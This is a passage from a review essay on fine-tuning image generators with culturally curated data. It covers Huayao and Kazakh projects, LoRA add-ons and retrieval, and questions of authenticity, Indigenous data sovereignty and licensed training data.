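The most informative of these studies, *Cultural Erosion or Innovation?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), consulted Huayao artisans. The Huayao are a small branch of the Yao people in Hunan, in southern China, whose women cross-stitch dense black-and-white designs on their skirts. In early trials, the researchers found that AI often mistook Huayao patterns for Japanese ones. They trained an add-on for SDXL on 152 pictures and showed the results to 18 artisans. Ten of them assessed pictures of a fish, a rat, a tiger, a dragon and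 a snake, and the researchers turned their comments into scores out of 5.

| What the artisans judged | Base model | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of black and white | 0.74 | 4.56 |
| Small patterns nested inside large ones | 0.0 | 4.42 |
| Whether the animal is recognisable | 4.36 | 3.86 |
| Accuracy of symbols | Close to 0 | 2.20 |

The scoring examples start at 1, so averages below 1 can't be right as they stand, but the gaps are still too wide to be an accident of scoring. With the add-on, the model learned the style very well but the symbols poorly, and its animals became slightly harder to recognise.

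FID did not detect this. The adapted model's patterns had an FID of 119.91 against half of the real patterns, and the other half of the real patterns had an FID of 119.36 against the same set. By that measure, the generated patterns were about as close to real Huayao patterns as the real ones were to each other, though the test used pictures from the training set. But the artisans rated the symbols only 2.20, and symbols are what they are least willing to change. One of them explained that a particular flower must appear on wedding skirts, while artisans can draw a tiger however they like. Another thought a generated dragon was beautiful but too fat, and said she could fix it as she stitched. Someone who can't stitch, or doesn't know the patterns, couldn't make that correction.

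Two projects on *ulos*, the woven cloth of the Batak people of Sumatra, Indonesia, take the same approach with similarly small datasets. *Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL* (2026) started with 237 pictures of motifs and kept 125 after removing blurred and distorted ones. Only six of the 237 came directly from weavers and a museum. But the captions record which Batak group a motif comes from, which could help a model distinguish neighbouring traditions.

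### Two collections on a national scale

A model can learn ornament from far fewer pictures than it needs to learn how people live, because a pattern is flat and repeats itself. In *CRAFT* (2025), Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues, most of them at the Russian company Sber, listed about 8,000 subjects from Russian and Soviet life, from samovars to cartoon characters, and searched the web for pictures of each. They then trained Sber's model, Kandinsky 3.1, on the resulting set of about 200,000 captioned pictures, using 416 high-end processors.

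Captioning took the most work. A captioning program described a woman in a *kokoshnik*, a tall Russian headdress, as wearing "historical or fantasy attire". Correcting such captions took people 5.23 minutes each on average and writing new ones took 4.52, so the team wrote them all by hand. At that speed, 200,000 captions take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Translating the captions into English also introduced errors. "Cosmonaut" often became "astronaut", and the model learned to draw Soviet cosmonauts with American flags.

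Twelve people compared pictures for 120 prompts the team had written. They preferred Kandinsky 3.1 to Midjourney 5.2, SDXL, the Russian model YandexART and the older Kandinsky 2.2, and rated it about level with DALL-E 3. The paper doesn't identify the twelve. More importantly, they didn't rate Kandinsky 3.1 as it was before the cultural training, and that version appears only in some example pictures in an appendix. Kandinsky 3.1 is newer than 2.2, so part of its lead over 2.2 may have nothing to do with the Russian data.

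CRAFT's rules for choosing pictures allowed elements of other post-Soviet nations' cultures, so a Kazakh yurt could enter the collection as part of Russian culture. The model may learn something true about yurts if the caption names the yurt correctly, but otherwise it would learn to mix the two cultures, despite the careful curation. The rules also rejected most blurred and "homemade" pictures, which would exclude many of the photographs that herding families take of themselves.

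The largest effort for a people with a pastoral past comes from Kazakhstan. In June 2025, the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University in Astana launched Beynele, a model that accepts prompts in Kazakh, Russian and English. In its announcement, ISSAI (2025) listed ornaments, national dress, steppe landscapes and everyday scenes among the training pictures. It called the model's output accurate, respectful and authentic, but gave no test results.

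ISSAI published the figures later, with the downloadable version of the model. According to the model's information page, ISSAI's *Beynele*, this version starts from Lumina-Image 2.0, an openly available model. Its cultural training set has 196,000 captioned examples made from about 73,000 different pictures. The table gives scores on ISSAI's own 750-prompt test and on three general tests of whether a model follows instructions or uses world knowledge. Higher scores are better.

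| Test | Lumina-Image 2.0, the starting point | Qwen-Image, a general model | Beynele | Beynele with "prompt mediation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh test (1 to 10) | 4.85 | 6.51 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| GenEval | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| WISE | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| UniGenBench++ | 64.98 | 78.36 | 65.53 | 68.89 |

The Kazakh score rose by half over the starting model's, a comparison that CRAFT lacks. But ISSAI wrote the test, and the judges were two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL, which scored how closely each picture resembled a real reference picture. The reference should help them notice a wrong crown on a yurt, but GPT-4o was poor at judging shape even with a community's own checklist, and these models may share that weakness. Having a few Kazakh raters score a few hundred of the same pictures would resolve much of this doubt.

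Qwen-Image also deserves attention here. ISSAI did not adapt it, yet it closed about two-thirds of the gap between Lumina and Beynele on the Kazakh test and beat Beynele by a wide margin on GenEval and UniGenBench++. A developer with a small budget might therefore gain more from choosing a stronger base model than from curating data for a weaker one, and could then add the curated data on top. (One of the judges comes from the same company as Qwen-Image, which could have helped it a little.)

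Prompt mediation, presumably some form of automatic rewriting, raised all the general scores but lowered the Kazakh score. That fits the evidence that rewriting a prompt can make the picture less faithful to what the user named.

### What the tests left out

Nearly all of these tests use prompts that name the culture or a pattern that belongs to it. The table shows how far each project's testing went beyond such prompts.

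| Project | Subjects | Prompts that name no culture | General ability after training | Other cultures after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoFT | Everyday life in nine categories | One example | Slightly worse | No test reported |
| CRAFT | 17 categories of Russian and Soviet life | No test reported | No test reported | No test reported |
| Beynele | People, buildings, food, landscapes, objects | Not tested for which culture appears | About the same | No test reported |
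| Mongolian, Miao and Huayao patterns | Ornament | No test reported | No test reported | No test reported |

There is almost no evidence on whether training on a curated dataset reduces omission by default, where a model leaves out marginalised cultures when the prompt names no culture. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues aim both to depict named cultures accurately and to produce varied pictures when the prompt names none, but they acknowledge that their method concentrates on accuracy. They show one set of pictures for "a photo of a person" in which the adapted model's people look more varied than the base model's. This is encouraging, but far too little to support a conclusion.

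Training on a curated dataset may also change little when a prompt doesn't name the culture. An add-on trained on captions such as "traditional Korean houses" mostly affects prompts with similar words, so "a house" would give a result closer to the base model's. A developer using Kazakh images could train the add-on more heavily, or leave the culture's name out of the captions, until every house came out Kazakh. A Kazakh school might want that, but a worldwide service would only be replacing one default with another, when it needs variety to correct the omission.

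Which product people use matters more for omission than how a model is trained. The Times of Central Asia's *Made in Kazakhstan* (2025) reports that American apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini remain far more popular in Kazakhstan than local models. Improving Beynele does not change what those apps draw for "a family at home".

Curated training helps with the distortion that appears when a prompt names a tradition. Raters preferred the adapted model in the Miao study and in all five countries of the SCoFT study, and the Huayao artisans gave it much higher marks for style. The gain is less certain for details that carry meaning, as the artisans' score for symbols shows. Training on ornament also doesn't by itself improve images of daily life. A model trained on eight Mongolian patterns doesn't learn from them how a ger is held up, who sits where inside it, or what a Mongolian office worker wears.

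Tests of scenes can miss flattening too. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a set of Arabic AI models, including an image generator tested on 1,000 prompts about social and cultural life. Gemini scores each picture on 12 criteria, including clothing and modesty, Islamic context and Arabic cultural alignment. With only one picture per prompt, repetition is easy to miss, as it was in *CulturalFrames*. One prompt asks for an Arab man praying in the desert at sunset, and a model that drew every Arab scene that way would score well on that prompt.

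Training on a curated dataset doesn't change what the filters block, because they are separate from the image model. For example, Liu and Huang list swastika designs among the classic Mongolian patterns. Even if an add-on drew them well, a filter could still block the prompt or the finished picture. People who run an open model on their own computer can avoid such filters, with or without the fine-tuning.

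### Overfitting, forgetting and one add-on per culture

A model overfits when it learns the training examples themselves instead of what they have in common. This is likely with small datasets, such as those for traditions with few pictures. Liu and Huang saw it when they repeated each picture 40 or 60 times per round of training. After the second round, the model stopped responding properly to prompts and produced nothing usable. With 20 repetitions, Mongolian features grew clearer up to the fifteenth round.

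Milder overfitting is harder to see because the pictures look excellent, even though they resemble the training pictures. The SCoFT paper measured this by giving adapted models the captions they had trained on and comparing the results with the original pictures. With a penalty against memorising, one similarity score fell from 0.836 to 0.808, where 1 means identical, so much of the resemblance remained. The penalty also increased the variety among pictures for new prompts by about a fifth. Overfitting flattens a marginalised tradition in another way, by making one family's tent represent everyone's.

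Developers often enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of its pictures. In *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* (2026), the other ulos project, a team with 88 fragments of cloth rotated the images by up to 30 degrees, flipped them and changed their brightness. Flipping is harmless for a symmetrical weave but would be a mistake for clothing. The AI illustrations of Tibetan life included robes that closed in the wrong direction, and training on mirrored photographs would teach a model the same error.

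The opposite risk is forgetting, where a model gets worse at what it could already do. The evidence on this is fairly reassuring. On 500 everyday pictures from a standard collection, SCoFT's distance score, where higher is worse, rose by about 10% on average. It rose most for the Indian add-on, by 24%, and improved slightly for the Korean and Mexican ones. ISSAI mixed 109,000 "anchor" examples from the base model into Beynele's training data, about a quarter of the total, presumably to preserve its general skills. Beynele's scores on the general tests stayed within a few points of Lumina's, but ISSAI doesn't report a version without the anchors, so something else may explain this.

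General tests would miss the kind of forgetting that matters most here. ISSAI warns that strong cultural specialisation can shift details of a prompt. If a user asks Beynele for a Mongolian ger, or a Kyrgyz yurt with its own style of felt, the model could easily draw the Kazakh version after training on 196,000 Kazakh examples. The image would still get full marks on GenEval, which tests things like the number and colour of objects. Testing a few dozen prompts for neighbouring traditions before and after training would take very little work, but none of these projects reports doing so.

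Separate add-ons for each culture seem to avoid the problem, since nobody needs to load the Kazakh one for a Mongolian prompt. But then somebody has to build an add-on for every tradition and choose the right one each time. SCoFT's two and a half hours of computing per country is a small price, while finding contributors, pictures and captions has to start again for each. Loading several at once doesn't work as neatly as it sounds, because the corrections simply add up:

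W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

If a Kazakh add-on (B₁A₁) and a Mongolian one (B₂A₂) are used together, both affect every picture, whichever people the prompt names. Each add-on was trained without the other, so nothing in the training kept them from interfering. Traditions that share felt and lattice walls would likely be blended, which is the fault the add-ons were meant to fix. This prediction follows from the arithmetic of LoRA, but these projects didn't test it.

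### Giving the model a photograph instead

A system can also leave the model's weights alone, search a collection for photographs of the named object, and give them to the image model together with the prompt. The model then doesn't need to have learned what a snake boat's stern looks like, as long as it can copy the shape from a photograph. In the Vietnamese test of SAVIER, photographs accounted for most of the improvement over rewritten prompts.

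SAVIER also has a safeguard that fine-tuning lacks. Before it proposes a correction, Thai and colleagues have a language model list a few visible features of the object, along with descriptions that distinguish it from similar objects. Each item needs a quotation and the URL of its source. A simple program then deletes any feature whose quotation doesn't appear word for word on that page. If the finished picture has a wrong feature, a person can trace it to its source and correct it for everyone. With LoRA, the mistake is somewhere among thousands or millions of trained weights, and the usual remedy is to correct the dataset and train again.

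Retrieval avoids forgetting because it doesn't change the model. One system can serve hundreds of traditions, and a community could add or withdraw a photograph the same day. But retrieval depends just as heavily on curation. A wrong label on one photograph of a Kyrgyz yurt would spoil every picture that used it, while a LoRA add-on trained on it and a hundred others might average the error out. Each reference also shows only one example, so the same yurt may appear repeatedly unless the collection is varied and the system picks from it at random.

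None of these projects compares fine-tuning with retrieval on the same objects, so they don't show which works better. Vasilev and colleagues list retrieval among their next steps for Russian culture, which suggests that even 200,000 captioned pictures left gaps they would rather fill with retrieval. Retrieving a photograph is enough for an object with a fixed form, such as a drum or a headdress, but fine-tuning has more to offer for things that no single picture shows, like the range of homes Kazakh families live in now.

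Retrieval could also help with omission, although these projects use it only for subjects that the prompt names. For the prompt "a house", a system could choose reference photographs from a varied collection of the world's homes so that yurts sometimes appeared, but the people who assembled the collection would have to decide how often.

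## Who curates, what counts as authentic, and who consents

People choose the pictures and write the captions for every curated dataset. An accuracy score can't show whether they chose well, because it compares the model's pictures with reference pictures that people also chose. If the reference pictures for Beynele's Kazakh test include stage costumes, a model gains points by drawing stage costumes.

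### Which Kazakh dress is authentic?

*Tailor-Made*, Issemberdiyeva's essay for the online magazine Qalam, traces much of what people now regard as traditional Kazakh dress to Soviet theatre. In 1936 Moscow hosted a festival of Kazakh art, one of a series for the Soviet republics. Workshops sewed thousands of outfits for these festivals, and the first Kazakh stage costumes date from this period. The designers merged the dress of different tribes, regions and ages into one national image, and covered whole garments in ornament. Films, museums, posters and book illustrations then spread the new look.

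Clothing looks plainer in older pictures. In an 1899 photograph by the ethnographer Samuil Dudin, a wealthy man, his wife and their daughter wear clothes with almost no ornament, while patterns cover the trunks and cabinets behind them. Issemberdiyeva suggests that motifs from household furnishings moved onto clothing in the Soviet period. Older garments also carried information that the stage versions lost. The shape of a *kimeshek*, a married woman's white headdress, and the way she tied it showed her age, status and tribe.

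This may help explain why the Kazakhstan group in *Back to the Communities* found the clothes in Gemini's pictures too heavily patterned. The model may have accurately learned the look of Soviet stage costumes from pictures captioned "Kazakh national dress".

Issemberdiyeva relies on a comparison of photo and film archives, and she says in-depth research is still limited. Part of the contrast may come from comparing everyday clothes with festive ones. Dudin's subjects included a wedding and the milking of a mare, and people presumably dressed up more for the wedding. But the broad claim still matters to anyone building a dataset. El.kz wants museums to digitise their collections, and Soviet museums displayed mostly festive dress. By the 1960s the *qasaba*, a gold-embroidered women's headdress, was on a list of "unnecessary items" due to leave the Central Museum of Kazakhstan. A model trained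 on museum pictures would learn the version of the tradition that curators kept.

But Kazakhs have worn the stage costume at celebrations for generations, so it would be a mistake to call it fake. Issemberdiyeva herself argues that every culture is a hybrid and keeps changing. The oldest picture isn't neutral either, because Dudin's expedition was meant to show the world that the Russian Empire had its own "exotic natives", and his photographs went on display at the 1900 Paris Exposition. So a developer can't settle what is authentic by picking the earliest source.

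The best reply is to record where each picture comes from and keep several versions side by side. For Kazakh dress, the main kinds of source would be these:

| Source | What it shows | What the caption should make clear |
|---|---|---|
| Dudin's photographs, 1899 | Plain, often quilted clothes with little ornament | The photographer, place and imperial purpose |
| Stage costumes from 1936 onwards | What performers wore | That a designer made them for the stage |
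| Soviet museum displays | Mostly festive dress | The occasion, region and wearer's age, if known |
| Recent ethnic-style fashion | Modern cuts combined with older and Soviet elements | The designer and year |

The caption "Kazakh woman in traditional dress" would fit all four rows, so a model trained on it would blend them. With specific captions, the model could learn to distinguish them, and a user could ask for any one. If a prompt gave no date, the model would still need a default, and strong guidance would probably favour whichever pictures best fit the words "national dress". For those prompts, a system could return several pictures and label each with its period.

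Such captions are slow to write. Each caption in CRAFT, the Russian dataset, took about five minutes, and that didn't include dating anything. Some garments would need the label "date unknown", and captions can't make up for the garments that no museum kept.

### A country's picture of itself

Curators of a national dataset also have to decide who belongs in the nation. Kazakhstan is home to Russians, Uzbeks, Uyghurs and many others as well as Kazakhs. Issemberdiyeva writes that on the Day of Unity of the People, members of different ethnic groups customarily appear in "national costumes" and perform "national dances", and official media are full of these images. A dataset built from them would include minorities, but would mostly show them in costume or dancing.

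Soviet posters usually showed Russians in modern clothes and other peoples in traditional costume, which implied that modern life was Russian. A heritage dataset can similarly make a living people seem to belong to the past, even if every garment in it is correct. A Kazakh dataset that showed Kazakhs in modern clothes and Uyghurs in traditional costume would repeat the problem with a smaller ethnic group.

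Nobody seems to have measured how a national dataset changes a model's pictures of minorities. The closest case comes from a three-day workshop held at Yonsei University in Seoul in December 2024, which Choi and Bucher describe in *Democratising Artificial Intelligence through Culture*, a report for the German cultural institute ifa. AI pictures of Seoul typically show palaces, towers and clean modern buildings with hardly any people. They often match the image that the South Korean government promotes, which leaves out many of the city's residents.

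In a study by Choi and Bucher, eight participants each chose 25 to 30 of their own photographs that they would label "photo of Seoul", and described what the city meant to them. One lived on the outskirts and often saw water deer and wild boar. An activist sent mostly pictures of rallies and the city's queer festival, frustrated that people were treating queer protesters as something new. The participants tagged their pictures, and the team used them to train LoRA add-ons for Stable Diffusion XL. Choi and Bucher call this "critical data injection", which means adding chosen data to a model to counter its bias.

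The team then generated pairs of pictures, one with the add-on and one without, using the same prompt, starting noise and settings. The pictures made with the add-on showed neighbourhood corners, protest banners, rainbow flags, children and urban wildlife.

Just 200 to 240 personal photographs were enough to change what a model draws for a plain "photo of Seoul". This is useful because most cultural fine-tuning projects concentrate on heritage, while this one covered present-day life. But the report shows only three pairs of images, and nobody outside the project rated them. Almost any collection of phone snapshots would probably pull the model away from postcard views, so the pairs don't show that the new images are more representative of Seoul. The participants were mainly researchers, students and writers, and a group of market traders or building workers would have brought different photographs.

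Choi and Bucher acknowledge that a community's data isn't automatically good, since a local group could collect racist pictures and train a model on them. They respond that people could choose not to use such a model, which is harder when everyone depends on one commercial system. They also propose publicly funded councils, with members from many social groups, to oversee local models and distribute money, much as councils oversee German public broadcasters. Such a council could give minorities a say in how they appear in a national dataset, if they get seats.

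### Indigenous artists and their own tools

The AIAI project in Latin America gave people more control of the tools. In early 2023, 18 members of Indigenous communities in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru tried to make pictures of themselves and their cultures with Midjourney (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation*). The results were stereotypes with little accurate detail about particular peoples. The project's slides, *'These Aren't My Relatives!'*, include pictures prompted with only a people's name, such as "Tikuna" or "Kaingang".

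The participating artists disliked the pictures but liked making them, because they felt more in control of how they were portrayed. This complicates the usual complaint about stereotypes. Scoring each picture would have recorded a failure and missed the sense of control the artists valued.

The team responded by building its own tool. Work began in early 2024, according to *AIAI*, a summary of the project. The tool runs Stable Diffusion offline, and the artists can train add-on models on material they choose, such as textile patterns, faces and clothes. Exhibitions in Leeds, Santiago and Dublin have shown the results. The project, which involves the Brazilian organisation Thydêwá, also produced a book, *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity* (University of London Press, September 2026). The book covers using AI to imagine Indigenous futures, which is one way to counter the frozen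 heritage image because archives only show the past.

Rauh and colleagues give no ratings of the new pictures, so it's unclear how much more accurate they are than Midjourney's. They also describe practical obstacles. Computers are designed for users with private logins and private files, which fits badly with a group that looks after its images together. Some participants had poor internet connections and worked on small, often broken phone screens. An offline tool keeps the data under the group's control, but the group also has to keep the machine running.

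### Designs that only some people may make

An accurate picture can still break a rule about who may make it. In Australia, according to Macquarie University's *Report calls for AI road map* (2025), each Indigenous artist uses particular patterns to record the stories and knowledge of their Country, the land their people belong to.

In *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, Stasiuk and McMullan say that image models blend Indigenous traditions because training images are poorly labelled. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each specific to a place and a people, but training images may not be labelled with the language group. Stasiuk and McMullan saw one generator put a Papuan headdress on a man meant to be an elderly First Nations Australian. They suggest adding more specific information to the training data.

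More specific captions should reduce the mixing, but they would also make restricted designs easier to copy. Once a model links a pattern to the right group, anyone who types the group's name can generate it. Detailed captions therefore work well for Kazakh stage costumes, which anyone may wear, but are risky for sacred body markings. Someone with the authority to decide has to say whether a picture may go into the dataset before a developer checks whether it is correct.

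Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. First Nations in Canada use a framework called OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. *AI Reflections* (2025), from UBC Indigenous Initiatives at the University of British Columbia, notes that researchers collected much of the material in old archives before they had to obtain informed consent. Institutions later published and digitised it, and bots that gather AI training data are now likely to scrape whatever is openly accessible. The people recorded in this material may not have agreed to any of these steps.

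The best-known international framework is the CARE principles of 2019, which the Native Nations Institute's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) lists as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles for scientific data, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable across different systems) and reusable. A museum that followed only FAIR might put every robe online with a clear, machine-readable caption, and these captioned images would be ideal for training an image model. Under CARE, the museum would first have to ask whether the community benefits and who has the right to decide.

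The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which wrote the CARE principles, says in a statement with the same title that a people's own rules take priority where they exist, so that institutions answer to the specific people who hold the rights. This is the best available response to the question of who can speak for a community, but it works only where the community has such rules. The United Nations (2026) counts more than 476 million Indigenous people in thousands of communities. The Tuareg live in several countries and the Roma in many more, so a developer may find no single body to ask.

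An individual's permission isn't enough when a design belongs to a group. A photographer can license a picture of a painted dancer, and the dancer can agree to appear in it, but neither can license the painted design. The group also has to give permission before training, because withdrawing the picture later doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

### What Australian protocols add to copyright

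Australians use the term Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, or ICIP, for a people's rights in its heritage, including stories, languages, designs and ceremonies. Protocols for using this heritage are codes of practice and generally not law. Outsiders are expected to find the people with authority over the material, consult them, get their consent, credit the community and share the benefits. Developers who scrape the material skip all of these steps. Terri Janke and Company, an Indigenous-owned Australian law firm, points out that nobody can tell whether the cultural information an AI system finds online has any authority behind it.

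Copyright fills little of the gap. It is limited to 70 years, as Okely notes, so it does not protect the many designs that are far older. It also requires human effort, so an AI-generated picture that contains ICIP probably has no copyright.

Recent reforms mainly help artists who hold copyright. Morrow's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* (July 2026) reported that the federal government had ruled out copyright exemptions for AI, but that much First Nations cultural knowledge sits outside copyright and may go unprotected. A separate law is in preparation. The Office for the Arts' *Scope of the legislation* (2024) says that its first stage will deal with fake First Nations-style art, merchandise and souvenirs, and that later stages will address wider ICIP rights. In February 2026 the Queensland Law Handbook still described a stand-alone law as a government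 commitment. It isn't clear whether the first stage would cover an AI-generated picture that nobody sells as a souvenir.

### When inclusion does harm

Taylor and colleagues, who audited LAION's beauty filter, warn that greater "inclusion" in training data risks making the harms of image generators worse, even though adding pictures of a people seems the obvious remedy when a model draws them badly for lack of examples.

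Their argument concerns two groups that the filter favours, independent artists and photographers, and women. The 25 most common websites supply about 52% of images that scored 6.5 or more, compared with about 36% of those that scored at least 4.5. The sites that appear only in the higher-scoring list are mostly ones where these artists and photographers share or sell their work. They have lost jobs to image generators that their own pictures may be improving. Captions that mention women are also over-represented among the high-scoring images, and people use image models to make fake nude pictures of women.

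Taylor and colleagues expect these harms to grow but don't measure any increase, and they acknowledge that they can't know whether commercial systems use LAION's filter or data. They ran the filter on museum collections that include Indigenous art, but they didn't study how training a model on that art affects Indigenous peoples. Their reasoning still applies fairly well, since a model trained on real Wandjina paintings could produce more convincing fakes than the one on Facebook.

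Leaving a people out also does harm, because the model keeps showing users stereotypes of them. Which risk is greater depends on the subject. More photographs of Aboriginal nurses, football matches and kitchens would reduce flattening and are unlikely to expose anything secret, though the people in them should still have a say. Body designs and sacred figures are better left out unless their custodians decide otherwise. A community can also keep a model on its own machine, as AIAI's artists do, and include a design without giving it to everyone.

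### Licensed data is not culturally curated data

Some companies, including Adobe, present licensed training data as the responsible alternative to scraping. Adobe says it trains its Firefly image models on licensed content, such as its stock library, and on public-domain content whose copyright has expired, and that it doesn't mine the web. This answers the objection that other companies took artists' work without permission, but neither kind of content has to be checked for how it portrays cultures. Many colonial photographs are now out of copyright, including staged ones like those from the human zoos.

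The stock library also contains AI-generated pictures. In a September 2026 FAQ for the library's contributors, Adobe lists "generative AI content" among the material it considered for training Firefly between June 2025 and June 2026. Contributors get a bonus for this content, as they do for photographs and illustrations, but can't opt out of its use in training. Adobe may not have used every picture it considered, and whether it used the stock images with invented body markings is unknown.

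In April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated images, including some from competitors such as Midjourney. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* puts the share of AI-generated images at 5%. That is small overall, but the share could be much higher for a rarely photographed people. If a library held 50 real photographs of a group and 200 generated images, a model trained on it would get four-fifths of its pictures of that group from other models.

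An Adobe spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company checks all uploads to its stock library, including AI-generated ones, for copyrighted material, trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. An invented clan marking would pass these checks, and so would a real one that the contributor had no right to use, because it belongs to a community and not to a named artist or company. Adobe also promises "diverse representation" in its marketing for Firefly, which it describes in terms of gender, age and skin tone. A set of images could meet that standard even if everyone in it wore the wrong headdress.

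Adobe would need reviewers who know the traditions to check for these errors, and a way for a community to have a picture removed. It could start with a small part of the library, such as pictures whose titles or tags name an Indigenous people. Reviewers could keep the AI-generated pictures in that group out of training until someone from that people had looked at them.
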